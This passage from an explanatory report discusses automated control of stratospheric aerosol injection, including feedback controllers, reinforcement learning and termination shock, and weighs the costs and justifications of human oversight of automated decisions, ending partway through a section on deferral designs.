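$T_0$ is the global average temperature. $T_1$ rises when the northern hemisphere warms more than the southern, and $T_2$ rises when the poles warm more than the equator. The controller had to hold all three at their 2020 values until 2099 in a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions.

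At the end of each simulated year, the controller compared the three temperatures with their targets. It then calculated how thick the haze should be and in what pattern, and from that how much sulfur dioxide to inject at each of four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south.

The calculation had two parts. One was a forecast made in advance. The model world was warming by about 0.06 degrees a year, so the designers planned to thicken the haze by 0.011 a year, measured as optical depth (how strongly the haze blocks direct sunlight). The other part corrected the forecast's mistakes. For the global average, the correction after year $j$ was

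$$0.028\,\big(e_j + e_1+e_2+\dots+e_j\big),$$

where $e_j$ is how many degrees too warm year $j$ was. Suppose the first year is 0.2 degrees too warm. The correction is 0.028 × 0.4, or about 0.011, which is another year's worth of haze. If the second year is exactly on target, half of that correction stays in place, because the sum still includes the first year's error. This lets the controller offset a forecast that is persistently wrong.

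The forecast was wrong. The designers had based it on ten-year simulations, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to respond, so they overestimated how much to inject in the southern hemisphere. The controller reduced those injections without anyone diagnosing the cause. Over 80 years, the results typically missed the three targets by 0.19, 0.06 and 0.04 degrees, in a world that would otherwise have warmed by nearly 5 degrees.

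By the last year, the controller had set the annual amount of sulfur dioxide at 51 million tonnes, and the haze was about two and a half times as thick as at its peak after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The haze could reflect sunlight at the poles only in summer, so meeting the target for annual average temperature there made summers too cool and left winters too warm. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level.

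This test was also easy in one respect, because Kravitz and colleagues designed and tested the controller in the same model. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best injection latitudes differed substantially between two models. Injections worked best when concentrated at lower latitudes in the American model and at high latitudes in the British one. Nobody knows which model is closer to the real planet, although running a programme would gradually show this.

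### Letting a program learn the strategy

Designers of a controller like this must work out beforehand how each injection affects each target, which gets harder with more targets. *Reinforcement learning* replaces that step with trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score and learns which actions score well.

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed letting a reinforcement learning program choose one of ten amounts of aerosol for each of 73 latitude bands once a year, which gives $10^{73}$ possible combinations. Their climate model took about 15 hours to simulate one year, so they planned to train a neural network to imitate it in milliseconds. They did not report a trained strategy. Agrawal and Schroder de Witt (2023), in *Utilizing AI emulators*, describe a similar follow-up project.

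In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) trained a program to control haze in a simplified climate model. They doubled the carbon dioxide abruptly, and the program adjusted the haze monthly in seven bands to try to keep temperature and the balance of rainfall and evaporation near present-day values. Its score, where zero would mean no deviation, improved from −400 to −99 over 34 practice runs of 30 years each. The best constant haze scored −124, so the learned strategy reduced the deviations by about a fifth in comparison.

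Quan and colleagues have not yet compared the program with a controller like Kravitz's, so it is unknown whether learning works better than the older method. Their program also set the haze directly, whereas real aircraft can only release material at chosen locations, and the winds then spread it.

When cooling began only after substantial further warming, the program started with about 50% more haze than it would eventually need and took up to ten years to ease off. The oceans respond slowly, so a large initial dose restores the old climate sooner, as *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) also found. This result is worrying because a real deployment would need to start gently so that scientists could look for unexpected harm, and the program's score did not reward that caution.

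### Choosing a target and meeting it

A controller can calculate how much to inject, and where, to reach a given target, but it cannot determine what the target should be. Kravitz and colleagues aimed for the temperatures of 2020, but said that choosing the goals was "a task that we are not qualified to undertake". Someone on a low-lying island might want the cooler climate of 1900, while a farmer in Siberia might prefer one warmer than today's.

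The scoring formulas also contain such choices, which are easy to miss. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested scoring a strategy by the place whose climate changed most. Quan and colleagues used an average over latitudes. Suppose one strategy reduces rainfall by 5 percent in each of 100 equal regions, and another reduces it by 30 percent in one region and nowhere else. The first strategy scores better under the first formula, because its worst regional loss is 5 percent rather than 30. The second scores better under an average over the regions, because its average loss is 0.3 percent rather than 5. Both formulas are defensible, but people in the region that lost 30 percent of its rainfall would want to know who chose the average.

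Quan and colleagues also averaged around each circle of latitude before measuring the change, so a drought in India could cancel out extra rain in Mexico and the score would show no harm. Averaging this way is reasonable for a first experiment, but in a real programme it would be a political decision, even if it looked technical.

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold noted that the score could give extra weight to places with more people or less ability to adapt. More data won't determine what those weights should be. Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues more generally in *Position* that methods of this kind assume agreed goals and a safe way to learn by trial and error, which planetary problems lack.

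Agreeing on temperatures would not settle which intervention to use, who pays for the aircraft, or who compensates a country that loses its rain. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz show in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* that different interventions can maintain the same surface temperatures, because of how the ocean moves heat.

### One decision a year

Kravitz's controller produced four numbers a year, few enough for a committee to check and debate in time. Suppose the committee took three months to approve each annual increase, and the aircraft kept to the old amounts until then. At 0.06 degrees of underlying warming a year, the delay would add about 0.015 degrees of warming, less than a tenth of the controller's ordinary error.

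Money isn't a serious obstacle either. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) assumes a very large programme would cost \$12.5 billion a year to run after an initial \$50 billion. A review body with an extravagant budget of \$100 million a year would add less than 1 percent to the running costs.

Some events would leave less time to decide. After a big volcanic eruption, operators would want to cut injections within weeks or months to avoid adding to the cooling from the eruption itself. Marine cloud brightening, another proposed method, would need quicker attention because its effect lasts only days. Even these decisions would be slow compared with disconnecting a power plant.

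Keeping people involved in decisions about steering the climate would rarely slow those decisions much. The more likely problem is that people would decide badly, even with plenty of time.

### Blaming the weather

The most predictable mistake is judging the programme by local weather. Keys, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment*, examined ten simulations in which cooling began in 2035 and held global warming at 1.5 degrees. The simulations differed only in tiny details of their starting conditions. In one of them, 49 percent of the world's land still warmed noticeably over the first ten years. Depending on the simulation, between 10 and 55 percent of the world's people lived somewhere that kept warming. Beijing cooled or stabilised in some simulations and warmed in others.

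Keys and colleagues call this "perceived failure", but they measured temperatures and assumed that people judge by the ten-year trend where they live. News coverage could easily matter more, and it would be full of disasters. If each of 190 countries had a one-in-twenty chance of a severe drought or flood in any year, nine or ten would suffer one each year on average, with or without the programme, and politicians in each could blame the programme.

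Officials could also make the opposite error and dismiss real damage as bad luck, or credit the programme for a natural cool spell. It may take a long time to find out what really happened. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a statistical classifier to tell which of five injection strategies was in use from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. All five had the same global temperature target. The classifier needed 8 to 14 years of data, and at its best it was right 87 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. It also had the advantage of being trained and tested on data from the same climate model. A government that switched strategies after a bad monsoon would probably face several elections before anyone could tell whether the switch had helped.

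Here an automatic controller has an advantage. It also responds to natural swings, because its formula uses only the error and not its cause, but its designers chose weak corrections that take about 15 years to have nearly their full effect. An anxious committee could demand much larger corrections after each hot year. Stronger corrections act faster but make any feedback system less stable, so the committee might alternate between too much haze and too little.

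### Two hands on the thermostat

Automatic climate control works only if everyone accepts one set of targets. Suppose one state wants warming held at 1 degree above pre-industrial levels, another wants 1.5, and each runs its own controller. If both controllers can only cool, the second state's soon stops injecting and warming settles at 1 degree. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem, because whoever wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone.

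The second state might respond with *counter-geoengineering*, the term Parker and colleagues (2018) use in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* for technical ways of cancelling another state's cooling, such as adding a warming agent. If both controllers were equally strong, the temperature would settle at 1.25 degrees, which neither state wanted. Each controller would still be 0.25 degrees off its target, so both would increase their efforts every year until one state ran out of equipment. Automating the two programmes would make this contest worse, because a person would at least notice that it was pointless.

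Specialists disagree about how easily a lone actor could start geoengineering. Keys and colleagues write that a single country might be able to, because the method is relatively cheap and one launch site could be enough. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature. These views are compatible if starting is much easier than continuing. Parker and Irvine estimate that a large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields, and such a fleet would be hard to hide or defend.

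Uncoordinated injections are also easier to identify than changes within a joint programme. Petchetti and Visioni cite research in which a classifier could identify within about two years which of seven latitudes a lone actor was using. Inspectors watching the aircraft would know sooner.

### Termination shock

If a large geoengineering programme stopped suddenly, the greenhouse gases whose effect it had been masking would warm the planet quickly. The Carnegie Endowment lists this *termination shock* among geoengineering's global catastrophic risks. According to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, temperatures would rebound over roughly a decade, and one study found that species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate.

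Parker and Irvine say a shock requires that the cooling be large, the stop be sudden, and the programme stay off for many months. They estimate that about half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years, so stopping a programme that provides 0.4 degrees of cooling would add about 0.2 degrees in the first decade. That is near the lower limit of what they call a shock. Stopping Kravitz's programme in 2099 would add more than 2 degrees in a decade. For comparison, warming in the very high emissions scenario itself peaks at about 0.5 degrees per decade.

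The third condition gives people time to recover from an interruption. A month after the flights stopped, about 92 percent of the haze would remain, and it would take more than eight months to fall by half. SRM360 cites a finding that a one-year interruption would reduce the cooling by about 20 percent, and that the lost cooling would return soon after the flights resumed.

Nobody has a record from which to calculate the probability of a long interruption, so Parker and Irvine traced how one could happen. An attack would have to disable most of the fleet and every backup for months. An economic collapse would have to be enormous. They calculate that global output would need to fall by over 90 percent before the programme cost the 20 largest economies together more than 1 percent of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 percent. They conclude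 that termination shock is much less likely than earlier writers assumed, provided several countries can keep the programme going.

The economic part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because countries often neglect things they can afford. Parker and Irvine acknowledge this, citing New Orleans, where failed engineering let in the floods of Hurricane Katrina. They also note that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once, and fleets that shared software would be especially exposed. Many climate scientists remain worried. Pierrehumbert, Slingo and colleagues (2026) urged the public in *‘Termination shock’* to trust expert warnings about the planetary risks.

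A deliberate stop is harder to assess because it depends on politics. A government that came to power opposing the programme could ground its own aircraft, but other countries could replace them. Parker and Irvine therefore argue that no single country could end the cooling if many were able to supply it. People harmed by the programme might then have no way to stop it, especially if they were poor. Giving more countries their own aircraft would protect against termination, but it would also give more of them the means to act alone.

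### Binding the controller or letting people intervene

Governments could agree on targets and then forbid themselves to override the controller. This would protect the programme from panic after a hot summer and from a new leader who wanted to switch it off overnight. It would also make each country's behaviour easier for the others to predict.

The controller's weakness is that it corrects only the errors its designers told it to measure. Kravitz's controller would have kept holding its three temperatures for 80 years even if rainfall had moved away from a farming region. If a fault had made thermometers consistently read too warm, it would have kept thickening the haze. The people who set the targets would also bind people not yet born to an agreement that might rest on a poor climate model.

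Letting people intervene freely solves those problems but brings back the ones the binding rule avoided. A committee could respond to a failed monsoon that no formula covered, but it could also respond to one that the programme hadn't caused. If every member had a veto, a country could threaten to block the annual adjustment unless it got something unrelated in return. If a majority decided, the outvoted countries might start programmes of their own.

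One compromise is to let people change any target but limit how quickly the change takes effect. Parker and Irvine calculate that keeping the added warming to 0.2 degrees a decade would mean taking 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling. Cooling of less than about 0.4 degrees would need no limit, because even a sudden stop would add no more warming than that. A programme that only offset new warming of 0.25 degrees a decade would take 16 years to reach 0.4 degrees, so people could learn for that long and still stop at once. That is slightly longer than Petchetti and Visioni's classifier needed, although their simulated programmes cooled the planet faster, which made the differences easier to detect.

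Under a speed limit, a government elected to end a programme that provided 1 degree of cooling would need about a dozen successors to complete the phase-out. The limit would also apply if scientists discovered that the particles were destroying the ozone layer, when a fast stop or a switch to another material might be right. The agreement would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and governments would have to decide in advance who could declare an emergency.

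## Can a worse decision be justified because people made it?

Suppose a health service gets a million emergency calls a year, and a machine decides which callers get an ambulance first. When it acts alone, its errors kill 100 people. When dispatchers can override it, they save 20 of those people but make mistakes that kill 50 others, so 130 people die. The figures are invented, but Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern among physicians, who corrected some of a language model's errors but changed more of its right answers to wrong ones.

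Anyone who wants to keep these dispatchers has to justify losing 30 lives a year, and can't do so by claiming that people decide better. Philosophers and lawyers have argued instead that someone should answer for the decision, that the public should be able to understand and challenge it, and that people may not have agreed on what "better" means. The obvious objection to all these arguments is that callers die because of a principle they may not have shared.

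### Someone to answer for the act

When a machine kills someone by mistake, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. The worry became prominent in the debate about weapons that choose their own targets, where campaigners and some governments demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define meaningful human control by two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it, and must keep doing so if circumstances change. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures showed snow. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow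 a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks in the same way would fail the tracking condition, even if it had never hit the wrong tank.

Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who helped design or use the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, there is a responsibility gap even though nobody intends harm.

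This definition does not require anyone to approve each action. A commander who set the weapon's limits in advance may control it without being present, while someone in the loop who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree both with writers who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens and with those who think NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets are enough. They doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough, since a general would have to judge, among other things, whether a weapon could comply with the laws of war in a particular place and whether an enemy could hack it.

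A medical director who understood the ambulance software, set its priorities and answered publicly for its mistakes would satisfy the tracing condition. The director would be over the loop, and no dispatcher would need to override anything. The argument from responsibility therefore supports putting someone in charge of the software, but it is a poor reason to accept 30 more deaths. The 130 deaths already reflect any extra care the dispatchers took because they felt responsible.

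The Holy See has taken a more absolute view in the weapons debate, arguing that letting a machine control life and death is wrong however well it works. This would justify keeping the dispatchers even if their decisions were almost any amount worse, but it is hard to apply consistently. An implanted defibrillator decides by itself whether to shock a failing heart, and few people object. Perhaps the principle covers only decisions to kill, in which case it doesn't apply to dispatching ambulances.

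### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly protect the system by absorbing the blame for failures they had little control over. Within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, although the control room instruments did not directly show the operators how much cooling water was left.

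Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed, the autopilot switched itself off, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

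American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

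In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the woman, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she bore some blame. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring a system that seldom needed intervention, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

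Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became widely known almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the machine had given its operators no sign that anything was wrong. Operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, public accident in which they could see that something was wrong but were badly placed to fix it.

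The ambulance dispatchers would be in that position. Of the 130 deaths, 80 come from machine errors that they failed to catch, often with only seconds to decide. The health service would have given up 30 lives so that someone could answer for its decisions, and for most of the deaths that person would be the wrong one. *Humanwashing* quotes a similar warning from the researcher Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

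### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

A government needs *legitimacy*, the right to enforce its decisions on people who may disagree. Critics of automated decisions often appeal to this idea, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that they mostly do so without engaging with the political philosophy behind it.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher starts from the view that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, it could justify a process that respected everyone but reliably led to bad decisions.

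Danaher then argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. He calls government organised around algorithms *algocracy*. He models his argument on an older objection to rule by experts, which the philosopher David Estlund developed. This objection holds that even if some people know best, the rest don't owe them obedience without reasons they can understand and accept.

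Danaher thinks the danger is that people will adopt such systems gradually and for good reasons. Amazon's warehouses use an algorithm that puts goods wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers can find them only by following a computer's directions. The workers know what the system is for, and it wastes less than the old arrangement. Danaher argues that this much understanding is not enough when a government uses force. A taxpayer selected for an audit should be able to examine the factors that led to it, not just know that the program is good at finding tax evaders.

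But adding a person may not restore that understanding. Danaher points out that human reviewers may be unable to follow the algorithm either. If only experts can follow it, the public has to trust the experts, which raises Estlund's problem again. People's reasons can also be obscure. A dispatcher who can't say why one caller sounded more urgent than another is no easier to question than the software.

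Automation may even make a procedure fairer. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the majority may prefer human officials because the bias favours them. Danaher does not fully accept this, since programmers can build the same bias into the software. He still concludes that a loss of understanding must be weighed against gains in results and fairness, a much weaker claim than that algocracy is always illegitimate.

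Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations, and that algorithms do not seem to have obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that critics need a new basis for their case. They could argue that the officials who adopt an algorithm still have obligations, and may breach them by enforcing decisions they cannot explain.

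A more basic difficulty is that theories of legitimacy assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would happen if their minds were not comparable, using the hypothetical case of a superintelligent system with a limited role in government. COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal sentencing, is hard to examine because its developer keeps the formula secret, and publishing the formula would largely solve that. A 200-page judgment is hard to read, but a diligent citizen could follow it. A superintelligent system, however, might reason in ways nobody could follow even with every step in front of them. Forcing it to reason as people do would remove the advantage that made it worth using.

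The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way around this. He held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People then need to check only its record, without understanding how it reaches its decisions. Rost considers this the most promising defence of such a system, but doubts that people could check the record of a system vastly more capable than they are. They might not be able to tell what would have happened without it, or whether the right measures of success were used.

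Rost contrasts this with central banks, which also make decisions that most citizens can't follow. Legislators can read a central bank's published reasoning, question its governor and replace the leadership, and one of these checks can work even if another is weak. These checks would all weaken together with a vastly more capable system, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the system's work.

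A health service can count deaths per million calls, so the ambulance machine meets Raz's condition. Anyone who knows that 30 more people die with the dispatchers has already checked the machine's record. Rost's argument matters more for systems whose results nobody can compare with an alternative, such as one that managed a whole economy. But in those cases it would also be hard to show that human control made the results worse.

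### A right to a human decision

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. She got the error corrected only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes this case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as a powerful illustration of why people might want a right to have a person decide. European law partly recognises such a right.

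*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a rule based on data can be accurate for most people but wrong for someone unusual, so whoever uses it should consider how well it accounts for the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm a mistake would do. Treating someone as just another member of a group seems less reasonable when the decision can cause more harm.

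Huq nevertheless rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers whether it would make decisions more accurate overall, let people take part and hear reasons, give each case individual attention, or prevent wider harm to society. He finds that none of these grounds justifies a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the usual statistical sense, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent risk go on to do what it predicted. Huq's version also includes fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment.

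Appeals to a human reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which most of the students who challenge their grades have wealthy parents and deserved their low grades. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 grades, of which 50 are wrong, and 100 students appeal. Ten of them were graded wrongly, and a human reviewer corrects eight of those grades. The reviewer also wrongly raises 18 of the other 90. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 60, and the students who never appealed are worse off in comparison.

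Psyche recommends that reviewers look at the machine's overall performance as well as individual complaints. Correcting the machine then helps everyone with the same problem, including those who did not complain. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises Huq's aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

This is persuasive for errors that follow a pattern, but it would have been little comfort to Taylor. A background check can be well calibrated across a million applicants and still attach someone else's criminal record to one of them. A person can often correct such an error by checking whose record it is, without judging anyone's risk. The case for human review is good when a mistake is easy to verify and reverse, but weak for the ambulance service, because an appeal can't help a caller who has already died.

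Huq also describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up a more accurate machine-learning model under public pressure. The model predicted which homes had dangerous water pipes, and workers found pipes to replace at about 70 percent of the homes where they dug. In 2018 residents objected that crews were skipping their houses, and the city went back to letting people choose where to dig. The success rate fell to about 15 percent. Families with lead pipes waited longer, while other families learned that their pipes were safe. After years of false assurances from officials, residents had good reason to value that knowledge, but the success rate didn't measure it.

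### When nobody agrees what "better" means

Judging whether people make a decision worse requires a measure of how good the decision is. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable facts, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A judge must consider what an offender deserves when sentencing. A program that predicts whether the offender will be arrested again may be very accurate, but it doesn't measure what the offender deserves. If the judge then imposes a lighter sentence than the prediction suggests, a researcher who counts later arrests will record an error even if the offender deserved the lighter sentence.

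This objection does not always apply. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied had to consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding on bail, so misconduct was a fair measure of their performance. Huq accepts that machines should not make morally charged judgements, or decisions for which there is no suitable outcome to predict. His example is a job in which nothing measurable reflects how well someone performs.

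Disagreement about values may also explain some of the 30 extra ambulance deaths. Suppose the machine saves lives by keeping most ambulances in cities, where each can reach more people, while the dispatchers send more to the countryside. Suppose also that 110 people would die if the machine had to keep rural waits as short as the dispatchers do. Ten of the extra deaths then result from treating rural callers more equally, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that is justified. The other 20 result from mistakes that serve no one's values. If the public prefers the dispatchers' priorities, the health service should set the machine to follow them.

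This way of separating values from mistakes works only if someone can state the values beforehand. Sometimes people discover what they care about by discussing particular cases, and then no formula can replace the discussion. For example, it makes little sense to say that a machine would choose a target temperature for the planet more accurately than people would.

Officials may use disagreement about values to excuse incompetence. A dispatcher could defend almost any bad decision afterwards by naming some value it served. It is therefore reasonable to ask supporters of human decisions to say in advance which results they care about. If people do worse than the machine on every measure anyone proposes, disagreement about the right measure can't justify leaving the decisions to people.

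### The people who pay

Thirty extra deaths per million calls is a small risk for each caller, about 1 in 33,000, and someone might reasonably accept it for the sake of a human decision. American regulators value preventing a death at more than \$10 million. Even at \$10 million, the extra risk is equivalent to charging each caller \$300, and many people would probably rather have the money or the safer service.

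One answer is to let people choose a human decision for themselves, even if it is worse. Doctors already respect an adult's refusal of life-saving treatment, and the person who refuses bears the consequences. A patient could likewise insist on a human diagnosis after learning that it was less accurate. But if a caller chose a human dispatcher who then sent the ambulance to the wrong house, a neighbour might be left without one. Nobody can opt out of a planetary-scale system, so people who want humans to make its decisions impose the risks on everyone else.

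Societies sometimes uphold a principle even when other people are harmed as a result. Courts acquit defendants who are probably guilty when the evidence falls short, knowing that some will go on to hurt someone. The rule is defensible partly because it protects innocent defendants from prison. Supporters of human dispatchers should be able to name a similar benefit. If the dispatchers can't explain their decisions, have too little control to be responsible for them and can't hear an appeal in time, it is hard to see what benefit would justify the lives lost.

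A principle can be worth some loss of life if it protects something people value and those at risk have had a fair say in how much loss to accept. It is therefore important to know how much loss people would accept when they understand the consequences.

### What people accept in experiments

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from either a person or a statistical model. The researchers told them that the two were equally accurate on average, and made their estimates almost identical.

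When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and they tended to make smaller adjustments when they did correct a large error, even though a human check should matter most for large errors.

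Most of these students chose the model even when they had no control over it, so they were not especially afraid of algorithms. They attended a technical university, and predicting a stranger's test score is a low-stakes task. They also made the adjustments themselves, whereas people subject to a decision may care more about whether it is right than about whether an official can change it.

In a British survey experiment published in 2023, Laszlo Horvath and colleagues asked respondents to compare imaginary AI systems for processing visa and parking permit applications. The systems differed in accuracy, cost, human involvement and other features. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, as did higher accuracy and a way to appeal. But human involvement did little to make up for poor accuracy. For parking permits, respondents preferred limited human input to giving officials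 a lot of discretion.

Hypothetical permits are a poor guide to what people would accept if lives were at stake. No respondent had to say how many extra deaths they would accept to have a human decide, and a respondent might change their survey answer after a real death in the family.

People may also be satisfied with very little control. In an earlier experiment, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants change a model's forecasts by up to 10 percentile points and others by only 2. Both groups were much more willing to use the model than people who could not change it, and the size of the permitted change made little difference. A health service could apparently make its ambulance software more popular by letting dispatchers make only very small changes to its decisions. That would avoid most of the 30 extra deaths, but dispatchers could still be blamed for decisions they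 had little control over.

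## How can people be involved at a lower cost?

In most of the accuracy experiments, a person saw the machine's answer and then accepted or changed it. This relies on people to notice when the machine's advice is wrong, which they do badly. People can instead decide before they see the answer, take only the cases that are hard for the machine, check a sample, or choose between options. These arrangements catch different errors and take different amounts of people's time.

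### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and a machine judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the advisor arrangement on ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, nobody used the tree live. The paper took decisions that people had already made without AI and calculated what each possible pair of people would have produced. In live use, people might try less hard if they know that a colleague may settle the case.

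The first person and the machine disagreed in about a third of cases. When the machine was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer 34 percent of the time, while the second person in the tree chose its answer 71 percent of the time. When the machine was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own right answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person rejected the machine's answer 47 percent of the time. The tree therefore lets through more of the machine's errors, but it still did better overall because the machine was right in 77 percent of all cases.

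By the same averages, there are about 34 disagreements in 100 typical cases. The machine alone is right in 21 of them, the tree in about 21, and advised people in 17 or 18. On average, the tree recovered the accuracy lost in the advisor arrangement but was no more accurate than the machine alone, although it beat the machine on some datasets.

Suppose each person is right with probability $h$, the machine is right with probability $a$, and they all err independently. The tree's accuracy is then

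$$ha + h^2(1-a) + (1-h)ah.$$

The machine's answer stands unless two people separately reject it, so the tree beats the machine only if two people who agree are more reliable than the machine, which means

$$a < \frac{h^2}{h^2+(1-h)^2}.$$

If people are right 80 percent of the time, the tree is worth using until the machine is right more than 94 percent of the time. If people are right 60 percent of the time, that limit drops to 69 percent. The tree does much worse than the machine alone when people are close to guessing. In one dataset, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time and the machine 87 percent. By the formula, the tree would be right about 70 percent of the time.

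*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements. But if people's errors closely match both each other's and the machine's, the tree can't beat both the vote and the machine, however accurate the people and the machine are.

The tree takes more labour than the advisor arrangement because 20 to 49 percent of cases need a second person. Hospitals could reserve their senior doctors for those cases. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better when someone from the most accurate third settled disagreements than when they had AI advice.

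### Passing on only the doubtful cases

Under *deferral*, the machine decides the cases it is sure about and passes the rest to a person. Let $q$ be the machine's estimated chance of being right, $e$ the chance that a person would get the case wrong, $L$ the loss from an error and $c$ the cost of a review. The machine's expected loss is $(1-q)L$ and the person's is $eL+c$, so the machine should defer when

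$$q < 1-e-\frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose an error costs \$1,000, a review costs \$20 and the person errs in 5 percent of the cases they review. The machine should then pass a case to the person whenever its confidence is below 93 percent. If an error costs \$100,000, the threshold rises only to about 95 percent. No error cost would push it above 95 percent, because beyond that point the person is more likely than the machine to be wrong.

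MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, used a cautious version of this idea in which a radiologist still read every scan. Software scored each woman's scans, and radiologists read low-risk scans once and high-risk ones twice. This took 44 percent fewer readings than the usual practice of reading every scan twice, and it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the sorting alone may not explain the higher detection rate.

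A serious weakness of full deferral is that nobody reviews the machine's high-confidence errors. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 insurance claims, 9,000 with high confidence and 1,000 with low confidence. It gets 90 of the high-confidence claims wrong and would get 200 of the low-confidence ones wrong. If a person decides the low-confidence claims instead and gets 100 wrong, total errors fall from 290 to 190, for a tenth of the labour of checking every claim. Of those 190 errors, 90 are high-confidence ones that no person reviews.

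Such a system would not have consulted Stanislav Petrov, because his computers were sure of their false alert.

One remedy is to send people a random sample of the high-confidence cases too. This also gives them ordinary cases to compare with the difficult ones.

### Checking a sample

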